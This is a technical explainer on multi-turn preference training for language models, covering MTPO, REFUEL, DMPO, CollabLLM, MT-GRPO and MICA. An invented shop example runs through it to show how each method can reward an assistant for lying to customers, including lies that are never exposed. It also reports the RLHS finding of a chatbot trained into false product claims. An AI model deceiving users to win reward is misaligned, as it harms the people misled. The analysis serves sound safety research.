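The preference model $\mathcal P(s_{T+1}\succ s'_{T+1})$ is the probability that the judge prefers one finished conversation to another that began from the same context, such as the same lesson topic. Swapping the two conversations turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. Averaging over the conversations that two policies produce gives $\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$, the probability that the judge prefers a conversation from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$.

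Most preference training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every conversation has a hidden score and that the judge's choice depends only on the difference between two scores. This rules out cycles. Suppose a judge usually prefers friendly lessons to thorough ones, thorough lessons to brief ones, and brief lessons to friendly ones. No set of scores can reproduce those choices. MTPO drops the assumption and looks for a policy that holds its own against every rival:

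$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\ \mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by switching. A rival can always copy a policy and win half the time, so no policy is guaranteed to win more than half the time. In the cycle, if all three margins are equal, the equilibrium policy teaches each kind of lesson a third of the time.

Both players also pay the usual drift penalty:

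$$\mathcal P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')=\mathcal P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The divergence over whole conversations equals the sum of the divergences at each turn, averaged over the prefixes that the policy reaches. The user's messages cancel out because both policies face the same user. With the penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

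### From one verdict to credit for each turn

To assign credit within a conversation, Shani and colleagues define a Q-value based on preferences:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb E_\pi\!\left[\mathcal P(s_{T+1}\succ\pi')-\beta\sum_{k=t}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[s_k]\ \Big|\ s_t,a_t\right]$$

Apart from the penalty, this is the chance that the finished conversation beats one by the rival $\pi'$ if the model sends message $a_t$ now and then continues as usual. The rival starts from the beginning of the conversation, not from the current prefix. A message should be part of a conversation that beats all others, including those that would never reach this point.

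In the invented shop, the false claim about the battery leads to a sale 60 per cent of the time, the honest answer 50 per cent, and the current policy, which mixes the two, 51 per cent. Suppose the judge prefers a sale to no sale and picks at random when both conversations end the same way, and there is no penalty. Against the current policy, a conversation that ends in a sale wins with probability $0.49+0.51\times0.5=0.745$, and one that doesn't wins with probability 0.245. The Q-value is then 0.545 for the false claim and 0.495 for the honest answer, and their average, weighted by how often the assistant gives each, is 0.5. This gives the false claim an advantage of $+0.045$, half of the $+0.09$ it had when the sale itself was the reward.

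The value-difference lemma connects these local quantities to the global win rate. For an old policy $\pi$, a new policy $\pi'$ and any fixed rival $\bar\pi$,

$$\mathcal P_\beta(\pi'\succ\bar\pi)-\mathcal P_\beta(\pi\succ\bar\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\langle\pi'-\pi,\,Q^{\pi,\bar\pi}\rangle[s_t]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[s_t]+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[s_t]\Big)\right]$$

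The angle brackets stand for a sum, over possible messages, of each message's change in probability times its Q-value. If the shop's assistant goes from lying 10 per cent of the time to always lying at turn 1, the sum at that turn is $0.9\times0.545-0.9\times0.495=0.045$. Nothing else changes, so the new assistant beats the old one 54.5 per cent of the time. More generally, a policy that improves its expected Q-value at every prefix, after allowing for the penalty, also improves its win rate. The algorithm can therefore update each turn separately, even though the judge compares only whole conversations.

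When two moves work together, the lemma can also assign all the credit to one of them. In the earlier example of friendly advice followed by a lie, an assistant that switches from doing neither to doing both raises its sales by 30 percentage points. The lemma attributes the whole gain to the turn with the lie, because the Q-value of the friendly advice is calculated for an honest continuation.

### The update rule and its guarantee

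In each round $k$, the current policy plays against itself and then changes according to

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\beta\eta_k}\;\pi_k(a\mid s)^{1-\beta\eta_k}\;e^{\eta_k Q^{\pi_k,\pi_k}(s,a)}$$

where $\eta_k$ is the step size. The exponential factor favours messages that lead to winning conversations, while the other two keep the new policy close to the current policy and the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, a step size of 1 and a reference model that lies 10 per cent of the time, the shop's assistant would go from 10 to about 10.5 per cent in the first round. At equilibrium it would lie about 15.5 per cent of the time. When the sale itself was the reward, the same penalty weight allowed about 23 per cent. Comparing conversations halves the advantage of lying here, so the penalty counts for twice as much.

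Shani and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium $\pi^*_\beta$. With $\eta_k=2/(\beta(k+2))$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\beta\,\|\,\pi_k)\ \le\ \frac{32\,T\,\mathbb Q^2}{\beta^2(k+1)}$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $\mathbb Q$ bounds the size of the Q-values. The guarantee holds for the latest policy, so there's no need to average over all the rounds. But the bound can be very loose. With five turns, $\beta=0.1$ and $\mathbb Q=1$, it falls to 0.1 only after about 160,000 rounds. The proof also assumes exact Q-values and a separate probability for every message at every prefix, which no language model has.

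A variant called MTPO-τ replaces the current policy in the self-play with a mixture of that policy and the reference model. It has a similar guarantee and did better in the experiments. Shani and colleagues suspect that a policy playing against itself becomes too predictable, so the judge compares two nearly identical conversations. The mixture adds variety but requires keeping an additional policy.

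The same update can also use an ordinary reward, a version the paper calls multi-turn RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A reward model learns Bradley–Terry scores for finished conversations, and its score replaces the chance of beating the rival. The reward model then stays fixed, while the rival in MTPO improves along with the policy.

### A critic with one value per turn

The practical version samples two conversations from each context. A preference model, trained in advance on labelled pairs, estimates the probability that one is better than the other, and this takes the place of the final reward. A critic estimates the value of each prefix before the model's next message. Training then minimises

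$$-\hat A(s,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})[s]$$

for each message, where $\hat A$ comes from generalized advantage estimation. All the tokens in a message share its advantage, so MTPO assigns turn-level credit, although its feedback is a single verdict on two conversations.

With a trace weight of 0.95 per turn, the opening message of a ten-turn conversation still gets about 63 per cent of the credit for an unexpected result at the end.

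Comparisons also add noise, because the rival may win or lose a sale by luck. In the shop example, if credit came straight from the final verdict, without a critic, it would take about 242 false claims to meet the earlier two-standard-error yardstick, compared with 119 when the sale was the reward.

### Teaching a simulated student

The first experiment used Education Dialogue, a set of simulated lessons that Shani and colleagues created and released. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, on topics such as photosynthesis and the French Revolution. Each student prefers a certain way of learning, such as hands-on activities, and may become rude, anxious or disengaged if the teacher uses another. The teacher also has a favourite method and doesn't know the student's preference at the start, so adapting early can improve the rest of the lesson.

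The researchers used these conversations to train two models from T5, an older Google family, one to play the teacher and the other the student. Only the teacher then went through reinforcement learning. (*One Model, All Roles*, a later paper on conversational self-play, uses the term in a different sense: in *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model learns by playing all the participants.)

To test whether comparing whole conversations gives better feedback than comparing single replies, the researchers also trained teachers on pairs of replies to the same prefix. In one baseline, the judge read the two replies and predicted which would lead to a better lesson. In the other, they simulated the rest of the lesson after each reply, and the judge compared the results. (REFUEL, another training method, also resamples continuations from a shared prefix.) They trained one version of each baseline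 with ordinary RLHF and another with Nash-MD, the single-turn method that MTPO builds on.

The table shows how often each teacher's lessons won when Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, was the judge. Each figure is the average of three training runs of that method.

| Training method | Wins against imitation only | Wins against MTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | | 9.1% |
| RLHF on judged replies | 83.6% | 39.2% |
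| RLHF on replies judged after playing on | 80.3% | 39.6% |
| Nash-MD on judged replies | 65.3% | 28.1% |
| Nash-MD on replies judged after playing on | 67.6% | 29.8% |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 78.8% | 43.3% |
| MTPO | 90.9% | |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7% | 56.1% |

Multi-turn RLHF beat the two single-turn RLHF baselines about 60 per cent of the time, but it did slightly worse against imitation than either of them. Its results varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of five or six percentage points in the direct comparisons.

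Gemini Ultra, which had supplied the preference labels for training, judged replies in a smaller set of comparisons. With 770-million-parameter models, MTPO-τ beat RLHF in 72.3 per cent of comparisons and multi-turn RLHF in 71.2 per cent. With 3-billion-parameter models, these figures rose to 95.1 and 86.1 per cent.

Surprisingly, playing the lesson to its end after each reply worked no better than having the judge guess the outcome, even though playing it out comes close to measuring a Q-value. Shani and colleagues suggest that the measurements go out of date as the teacher changes. They also point out that comparing two replies to the same prefix can't show that a completely different lesson would have been better.

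These results support feedback on whole conversations, but they are weaker evidence about credit assignment. MTPO and multi-turn RLHF use the same kind of critic, so the difference in their results must come from something else, most likely the rival that changes during training or the preference model. The experiment didn't test MTPO with token-level credit or with one shared signal for the whole conversation.

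### Selling a car

In the Car Dealer task from LMRL-Gym, an existing collection of dialogue tasks, a T5 model with 770 million parameters tries to sell a car to a simulated customer for as much as possible. Another language model extracts the sale price from the finished conversation, and this price is the reward. For the methods that learn from preferences, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the prices from two conversations into a probability of preferring one over the other.

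| Source of feedback | Reinforcement learning on price | Multi-turn RLHF | MTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, or preferences computed from them | 58.4 | | 57.1 |
| A model trained on preference data | | 53.2 | 58.6 |

Each figure is the average price reward over five runs, with a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.2 or 0.3. MTPO with a learned preference model did as well as reinforcement learning on the price itself and clearly better than multi-turn RLHF. Its advantage over RLHF is odd because the preferences came from Bradley–Terry scores, which should suit RLHF. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model.

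So replacing the price with a comparison didn't weaken the dealer's pursuit of a high price. The reward didn't distinguish a high price won honestly from one won by lying about the car. The paper and its appendices report no measure of deception or honesty, and the only sample conversations come from Education Dialogue. The dealer may have learned to bluff, or only to refuse low offers.

Shani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and list the small T5 models and simulated environments as limitations. The simulated users matter particularly because the judge's verdict depends on how they react from turn to turn. *TRACER* (2026), a later paper on user simulation, finds that existing simulators do not adequately capture how behaviour over a dialogue shapes its outcome.

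The judge in Education Dialogue was also a language model, Gemini, and its instructions don't mention accuracy. It was told to look for clear, enthusiastic teaching and a student who feels free to ask questions, and to consider qualities other than whether the student understood the topic. In one of the sample lessons, the teacher includes "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War, and the student ends by thanking the teacher. Gemini might have marked the lesson down for this error, but its instructions didn't require it to.

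### What a judge can see in a finished conversation

Suppose the shop's assistant calls the battery new at turn 1, and an inspection report at turn 4 shows that it is two years old. A judge who compares only the replies at turn 1 has no reason to suspect the lie. At turn 4, a judge comparing two replies might prefer the one that leaves out the report, because it fits better with what the assistant said before. A judge who reads both conversations to the end can notice the contradiction and prefer the honest conversation. The critic can then assign part of the blame for the lost comparison to the false claim at turn 1.

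How often must the truth come out before lying stops paying? Suppose the judge ranks a sale above no sale but ranks any conversation with an exposed lie below both. The truth comes out with probability $e$, whether or not the customer buys. Against an honest assistant that sells half the time, a sale wins 75 per cent of comparisons, no sale wins 25 per cent, and an exposed lie wins none. An assistant that always lies therefore wins at a rate of

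$$(1-e)\,(0.6\times0.75+0.4\times0.25)=0.55\,(1-e)$$

This falls below one half when $e$ exceeds 1/11 (about 9 per cent). Honesty is then an equilibrium of this small game if there is no drift penalty.

If the truth comes out less often than that, a stricter judge can't help, because a win-rate objective can't penalise a conversation further once it loses every comparison, however serious the lie. With a numerical reward, the shop could deduct 10 points for an exposed lie, which would make lying score worse on average than honesty if more than about 1 per cent of lies were exposed. MTPO might therefore be worse than a numerical penalty at discouraging lies that rarely come out but do great harm.

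Many lies are never exposed. If the assistant says that another customer is coming for the laptop this afternoon, the transcript may contain nothing to contradict it. The exposure rate is then zero, and if the lie has the same effect on sales, lying wins 55 per cent of the time. The judge only has to prefer the ending, and needn't approve of the lie or even notice it. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem for evaluators who see only part of what happened. Reading the whole transcript solves it only when the missing fact appears there.

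### Preferences at every turn

Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, keep the game between two policies but have the judge compare the conversations at every turn. They prove that one of their algorithms, OMPO, comes within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of updates proportional to $1/\epsilon$, compared with the $1/\epsilon^2$ they give for the 2024 method. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the same line of work by comparing each reply with those of several rival policies, but it deals only with single replies.

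Wu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of feedback. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for one round on multi-turn conversations, and GPT-4o mini scored the results from 1 to 10. The average score was 6.22 before training, 6.46 after training on preferences about the end of the conversation, and 6.63 after training on preferences about the immediate reply. The kind of feedback made almost no difference on mathematics problems.

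This is consistent with the Education Dialogue results. Wu and colleagues explain that adjacent questions in their conversations are often unrelated, so judging an early answer by the end of the conversation mostly adds noise. In a lesson, by contrast, the teacher's first message affects everything the student says afterwards. Early turns should matter in conversational recommendation too, but *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) found only limited gains from methods that label whole trajectories. Methods that simulated several continuations at each turn left the model worse than it started, probably because of noise.

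The change also affects how much credit an early lie can get for setting up later turns. In the theory of Wu and colleagues, a message's Q-value includes the preferences at later turns, so an early lie can still get credit for what follows. In their conversation experiments, however, they saved computation by estimating the Q-value from the immediate comparison alone. As in training on single responses, neither an early lie nor a clarifying question then gets credit for its later effects. MONA also keeps later rewards from reaching earlier turns, and relies on approval given without seeing the outcome.

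## REFUEL: comparing two continuations of the same conversation

MTPO's judge compares two conversations that may share only a topic, so a critic has to estimate which turns made one better than the other. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes REFUEL, which needs no critic. It compares two conversations that are identical up to one turn and then diverge. On average, the difference between their final rewards comes from the replies at that turn.

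### One round of training

The current policy first holds a conversation with a user simulator. The program picks one turn at random, goes back to the prefix just before the model's reply, and has the policy write a second reply and play that version to the end too. Going back is easy in simulation because the prefix is only text. A reward model, trained in advance, then scores both conversations as wholes. Training minimises

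$$\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac1\eta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(a'\mid s)}{\pi_k(a'\mid s)}\right)-\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $s$ is the shared prefix, $a$ and $a'$ are the two replies, and $r(\tau)$ and $r(\tau')$ are the rewards of the two finished conversations. The policy $\pi_k$ generated both replies, and $\pi$ is its successor. Each logarithm measures how much more likely training has made a reply, so their difference measures how far training has shifted the policy towards $a$ and away from $a'$. The loss is smallest when this shift equals the step size $\eta$ times the difference in reward.

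Suppose the invented shop's assistant, which lies about the battery 10 per cent of the time, writes one false and one honest answer to the same question. Only the false one ends in a sale, so the reward difference is 1. With $\eta=1$, the loss starts at $(0-1)^2=1$. If a gradient step raises the probability of lying to 12 per cent, the logarithms become $0.182$ and $-0.022$, and the loss falls to $(0.205-1)^2\approx0.63$. Fitting this one pair exactly would raise the probability to 23 per cent. But in other pairs only the honest answer ends in a sale, or both answers have the same outcome, and the average difference is $0.6-0.5=0.1$. A fit to many pairs therefore raises the probability only to about 10.9 per cent.

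The loss comes from a smaller problem that each round tries to solve, which is to raise the expected Q-value without moving far from the current policy. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}$$

The normalising term $Z(s)$ sums over every message the model could send, so computing it is infeasible. But it is the same for both replies to one prefix, so subtracting one reply's log-ratio from the other's cancels it and leaves the difference between their Q-values. REFUEL replaces this with the difference between two observed rewards, which is correct on average. That is enough because a least-squares fit predicts averages.

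Each round of REFUEL penalises drift only from the previous round's policy. In the earlier calculation, a penalty with $\beta=0.1$ for drift from a fixed reference model held the assistant's rate of lying to about 23 per cent. With $\eta=10$, REFUEL would reach that rate in one round and about 94 per cent after five. Gao and colleagues used two rounds in their main experiment, and in another they added a penalty for drift from the original model.

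### The noise that a shared prefix leaves

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, a paper on training agents that use tools, split the credit that a whole-conversation method gives to one turn into three parts:

$$R-\mathbb E[R]=\underbrace{R-Q(s,a)}_{\text{later luck}}+\underbrace{A(s,a)}_{\text{this turn}}+\underbrace{V(s)-\mathbb E[R]}_{\text{earlier turns}}$$

In the shop, customers who believed the assistant at turn 1 buy 70 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 51 per cent. Everything the assistant says to them afterwards therefore gets an extra $+0.19$, whether or not it helps. This extra amount depends only on the prefix, so it adds noise without changing the average update. When two replies share a prefix, it is the same for both and cancels when they are compared.

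Luck in the later turns now affects both continuations, so the difference between a false and an honest conversation has a variance of $0.24+0.25=0.49$. At the earlier threshold of two standard errors, showing that lying increases reward takes 196 such pairs, compared with 119 false claims when the value of the opening is already known. Only a fifth of all pairs branch at turn 1, and only 18 per cent of those contain one lie and one honest answer. Getting 196 of them therefore takes about 5,400 pairs in total, against 1,200 conversations with ordinary whole-conversation credit. A shared prefix helps little with a lie in the first message, because there are no earlier turns whose influence it could remove.

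Sampling several continuations of each reply makes the estimate less noisy. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (2026) does this for a two-turn search agent, sampling four first queries and four continuations of each instead of 16 separate runs. In the shop example, using four continuations per reply while keeping the total at 392 would cut the variance to a quarter and the number of mixed pairs to 49.

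The continuations also depend on how the current policy behaves in later turns. In the earlier example, friendly advice at turn 1 led to higher reward only if the assistant later lied to the customers who had come to trust it. Detecting this benefit takes about 480,000 pairs that differ in the friendly advice if the assistant tells that lie 1 per cent of the time, but 58 pairs are enough if it lies 90 per cent of the time.

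RTPO could give early moves full credit sooner. It trains the last turn first and works backwards, so when it compares replies at turn 1, the later turns already follow their improved policy. Li and colleagues chose this order because a good early move can look useless if the model doesn't build on it. The same would hold for a deceptive setup move such as building trust, which would get full credit as soon as training reaches the first turn if the assistant has already learned to exploit trusting customers. This follows from the order of training, but the RTPO experiments don't measure deception.

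### Recorded conversations and the model's own

REFUEL is also meant to train the model on the conversation prefixes it will encounter in use. Training only on the last reply of each recorded conversation teaches the model to continue conversations that someone else began. When the model talks to users, its own earlier messages lead to prefixes that the training never covered. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift.

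Suppose the shop's records contain only honest sellers. An assistant trained on them never encounters a customer who has been told that an old battery is new and now wants the inspection report. If it trains on its own conversations instead, it encounters such customers after lying to them, and it can learn whichever reply the reward favours, whether that is correcting the lie or changing the subject.

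In the main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, on conversations of up to five turns. The opening requests came from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user, with instructions to read the dialogue and ask the next question. GPT-4 compared the trained model's dialogues with the original model's on 500 test requests.

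Four of the training methods use the same kind of update but differ in which turns they train and where the prefixes come from. The table gives win rates against the original model in per cent.

| Model or training data | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded prefixes, last turn only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Recorded prefixes, any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
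| Own prefixes, last turn only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Own prefixes, any turn (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

The second row resembles the MTPO baseline that played lessons to their end. Using the model's own prefixes added between two and three points, as did training any turn. These individual differences are uncertain because, with 500 dialogues, a single win rate varies by about two points by chance. However, REFUEL also had a higher average than the methods that used other update rules.

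The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to delayed rewards. The conversations in the third row had one to five turns, so training on the last reply covered every position, but the reward for each reply reflected only the conversation up to and including that reply. REFUEL, in the fourth row, also counted the turns that followed. Comparing the two comes close to testing whether credit for later turns teaches deception, but the model had nothing to gain in this task by deceiving its user, and nobody measured whether it did.

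Gao and colleagues emphasise that their 8B model beat the 70B model in long dialogues. It led by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 points at turn 5, but these leads could be due to chance. The 70B model was well ahead at the first two turns and on average. It had been through ordinary preference training, which Gao and colleagues say mostly treats each reply as a separate task, but it had not been trained on these requests or with this reward model. The 70B model also played the user.

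A second experiment used a fixed sequence of people's questions from existing datasets. REFUEL won 82.8 per cent of comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues and 79.6 per cent on UltraInteract, compared with 80.2 and 73.4 per cent for the best alternatives. The user's next question didn't depend on the model's reply, so the model could not have earned reward with a lie that changed what the user said or did next.

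### DMPO fits whole recorded trajectories

The derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on the same cancellation of $Z(s)$. Over several turns the cancellation fails, because the two conversations pass through different prefixes. REFUEL avoids the problem by branching from one prefix. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, keep the two trajectories separate and change the objective. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy reaches each combination of prefix and action, which leaves a single normalising constant for all prefixes. Adjusting for length then lets the constant cancel even when one trajectory is longer. The resulting loss is

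$$-\mathbb E\log\sigma\!\left[\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\ln\frac{\pi(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\ln\frac{\pi(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right]$$

where $w$ marks the winning trajectory, $l$ the losing one, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes everything in the winning trajectory more likely and everything in the losing one less likely, with weights

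$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

For five turns and $\gamma=0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16, so early turns count most, unlike in the 2017 negotiation experiment. The weights depend only on a turn's position in the conversation. If a sale began with a false claim and ended with a goodbye, DMPO would reinforce the claim about six times as strongly as the goodbye, whether or not the claim helped close the sale. A lie that appears in no winning transcript gets no such reinforcement, because DMPO never samples new conversations during training.

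Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on shopping, science and household tasks, using expert demonstrations as the winning trajectories and the model's own attempts as the losing ones. With unfiltered losing attempts, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lost the other two. A small $\gamma$ worked better when the losing attempts were full of repetition, because it gave their later steps less weight. They call the loss a good approximation because there may be no policy that produces exactly the pattern of prefixes and actions the theory requires.

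### CollabLLM looks two turns ahead

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, use simulated futures to score each reply directly. A reply's multiturn-aware reward is the average score of the conversations that could follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(a\mid s)=\mathbb E_{\text{future}\mid s,a}\big[R(\text{whole conversation})\big]$$

This is a Q-value with a shorter horizon, since simulating every conversation to its end would take too much compute. For each reply, the program samples three continuations of at most two turns each, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. The score $R$ is a comparison of the current solution with a reference solution, plus a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant is, minus a penalty for length. Ordinary algorithms such as PPO and DPO then train the model on these rewards.

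In one coding example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses what the user wants and writes the code, while the other asks first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the guess, but the multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question, because the user's answers led to correct code within the next two turns.

The trained 8B model solved 16.5 per cent of difficult mathematics problems in conversation, while the same model prompted to ask questions solved 12.5 per cent. On coding, the figures were 13.0 and 11.0 per cent. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut time spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the untrained model.

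Like CollabLLM, REFUEL goes back to a prefix of a conversation, tries a different reply and plays out what follows. The CollabLLM paper (Wu et al.) calls earlier multi-turn methods, including REFUEL, correlational because they learn from the rewards of finished conversations, which isn't a fair description of REFUEL. The practical difference is that CollabLLM looks only two turns ahead but averages over three futures, while REFUEL plays one future to its end.

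### A lie that the simulated user never discovers

Playing a conversation forward reveals the consequences of a misleading reply only if they occur in the simulation. Suppose that customers who ask for the inspection report discover the lie about the battery and leave. If 30 per cent of real customers ask, lying sells to $0.6\times0.7=42$ per cent of them, fewer than the 50 per cent for honesty. If only 5 per cent of simulated customers ask, lying appears to sell to 57 per cent. The estimated benefit is $+0.07$, when the true one is $-0.08$. Sampling a thousand futures would only measure the wrong number more precisely. (Resampling can also help to locate deception in a dialogue.)

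Simulated users probably do ask too rarely. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) likewise describes chat models as poor substitutes for human users. Neither result is about spotting lies, but an overly cooperative simulated customer is unlikely to demand an inspection report.

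A short simulation window makes this worse. If the claim comes at turn 1 and the report at turn 4, a simulation that stops after turn 3 misses the discovery even when the customer is suspicious. Simulating the whole conversation would catch it, but would still miss a laptop returned a week later.

CollabLLM has some protection against rewarding falsehoods because its score uses a reference solution. According to the prompt for its simulated user, someone with little knowledge "might not notice incorrect statements", but a falsehood that spoils the final answer still lowers the score. A falsehood that leaves the answer intact, such as a false claim to have tested the code, doesn't lower that score. The language-model judge wouldn't necessarily penalize it either, since it is instructed to consider only the final answer when rating accuracy.

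*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when users give feedback before they find out how the advice turned out. A chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products whose features only the chatbot could see. When shoppers rated the advice straight after choosing, training raised their satisfaction while the true value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained model falsely said that two of the three had it. Lang and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure.

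The remedy was to continue the simulation past the purchase. Another language model worked out whether the product met the shopper's needs, and the shopper rated the advice only after learning the result. Satisfaction and true value then rose together, and the chatbot told the shopper that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The simulated outcome must come from the facts about the product, not from what the chatbot said, because otherwise the chatbot could raise its rating by lying. This is easy when the simulator has a table of product features. But if the chatbot claims that another customer is coming for the laptop this afternoon, someone would have to tell the simulator whether that is true.

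## Turn-level credit from group comparisons and user reactions

GRPO compares only complete conversations and gives every turn in each one the same advantage, so a bad reply gets credit when a later reply makes up for it. REFUEL instead measures one reply's contribution by running the conversation twice from the same point.

Suppose a customer of the invented shop asks for a laptop for travelling, and the assistant generates four separate conversations from this request, each four turns long. In one, it recommends a heavy gaming laptop, the customer objects, and the assistant apologises, finds a lighter model and sells it. In the other three, it starts by asking what the customer needs. One of these ends in a sale, and two fail later over the price. With two sales and two failures, GRPO gives every turn an advantage of $+1$ in the successful conversations and $-1$ in the others. The turn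 recommending the heavy laptop therefore gets $+1$, and two of the three good opening questions get $-1$.

These errors average out over many groups, but longer conversations contain more of them. Zhang's survey cites software-engineering agents that averaged about 64 turns.

### Where to put the rewards

Some tasks offer rewards along the way, for example when a search finds a useful page. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of giving reward. A terminal reward scores only the final result. A delayed reward also scores the intermediate results, but gives the sum at the end. Per-turn rewards score each intermediate result at the turn that produced it. Delayed and per-turn rewards have the same total, so they differ only in when the reward arrives.

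Ordinary GRPO can use the first two. For the third, Wei and colleagues introduce multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO). At each turn before the last, it samples $G$ messages from the same prefix and normalises their immediate rewards within that group, which gives an intermediate advantage $A^I$. It normalises the final results separately to give an outcome advantage $A^O$. In a conversation of $K$ turns, every token of turn $k$ then gets

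$$A_{(k)}=\sum_{l=k}^{K-1}\alpha^{\,l-k}A^I_{(l)}+\alpha^{\,K-k}A^O$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, discounts later terms. An early turn still gets credit for the outcome, so a deceptive setup move can still profit from a later sale.

The researchers tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that searched Wikipedia once and then answered a trivia question. The model trained with MT-GRPO gave exactly the right answer 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.5 per cent for the one trained with GRPO and the merged reward. The model trained with GRPO and only the terminal reward scored zero and stopped making successful searches. MT-GRPO and merged GRPO used the same kinds of reward and needed the same number of samples in this two-turn task, so the gap between them comes close to isolating the effect of credit assignment. However, MT-GRPO also changes how much each kind of reward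 counts, because it normalises them separately.

The method doesn't scale to long conversations, because sampling $G$ messages at every turn requires $G^{K-1}$ trajectories for a conversation of $K$ turns. With groups of eight, that is 512 trajectories for four turns and about 134 million for ten. All the conversations in a group must also have the same number of turns.

PPO can use per-turn rewards without this branching, by placing each reward on the last token of its turn. On seven question-answering datasets, this raised average accuracy from 43.2 per cent with a terminal reward to 44.7 per cent. When Wei and colleagues instead made each turn a separate training example with its own reward, accuracy fell to 29.3 per cent. The model often earned high rewards for individual turns and then gave the wrong answer.

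### MICA: progress now and progress later

Group comparisons are difficult in emotional-support conversations because a distressed user's second message depends on the model's first reply. Four conversations with the same opening therefore have four different prefixes by turn 2. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to turns without matching prefixes, branching conversations or training a critic.

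After each reply to a simulated user, a judge model estimates how far the reply met three needs: to be understood, to be comforted and to feel able to act. Three coordinates record what the user still needs, and the distance $\phi_t=\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}$ is zero when all three needs are met. The reward for a turn is the reduction in this distance, and the return adds up the discounted rewards from that turn onward:

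$$r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t,\qquad R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i$$

MICA compares the return with the returns at the same turn number in other conversations from the same opening. It compares the immediate reward with those of all the turns in these conversations. The advantage mixes the two:

$$A_t=\alpha\,\frac{R_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each comparison group. The researchers set $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.95$ per turn.

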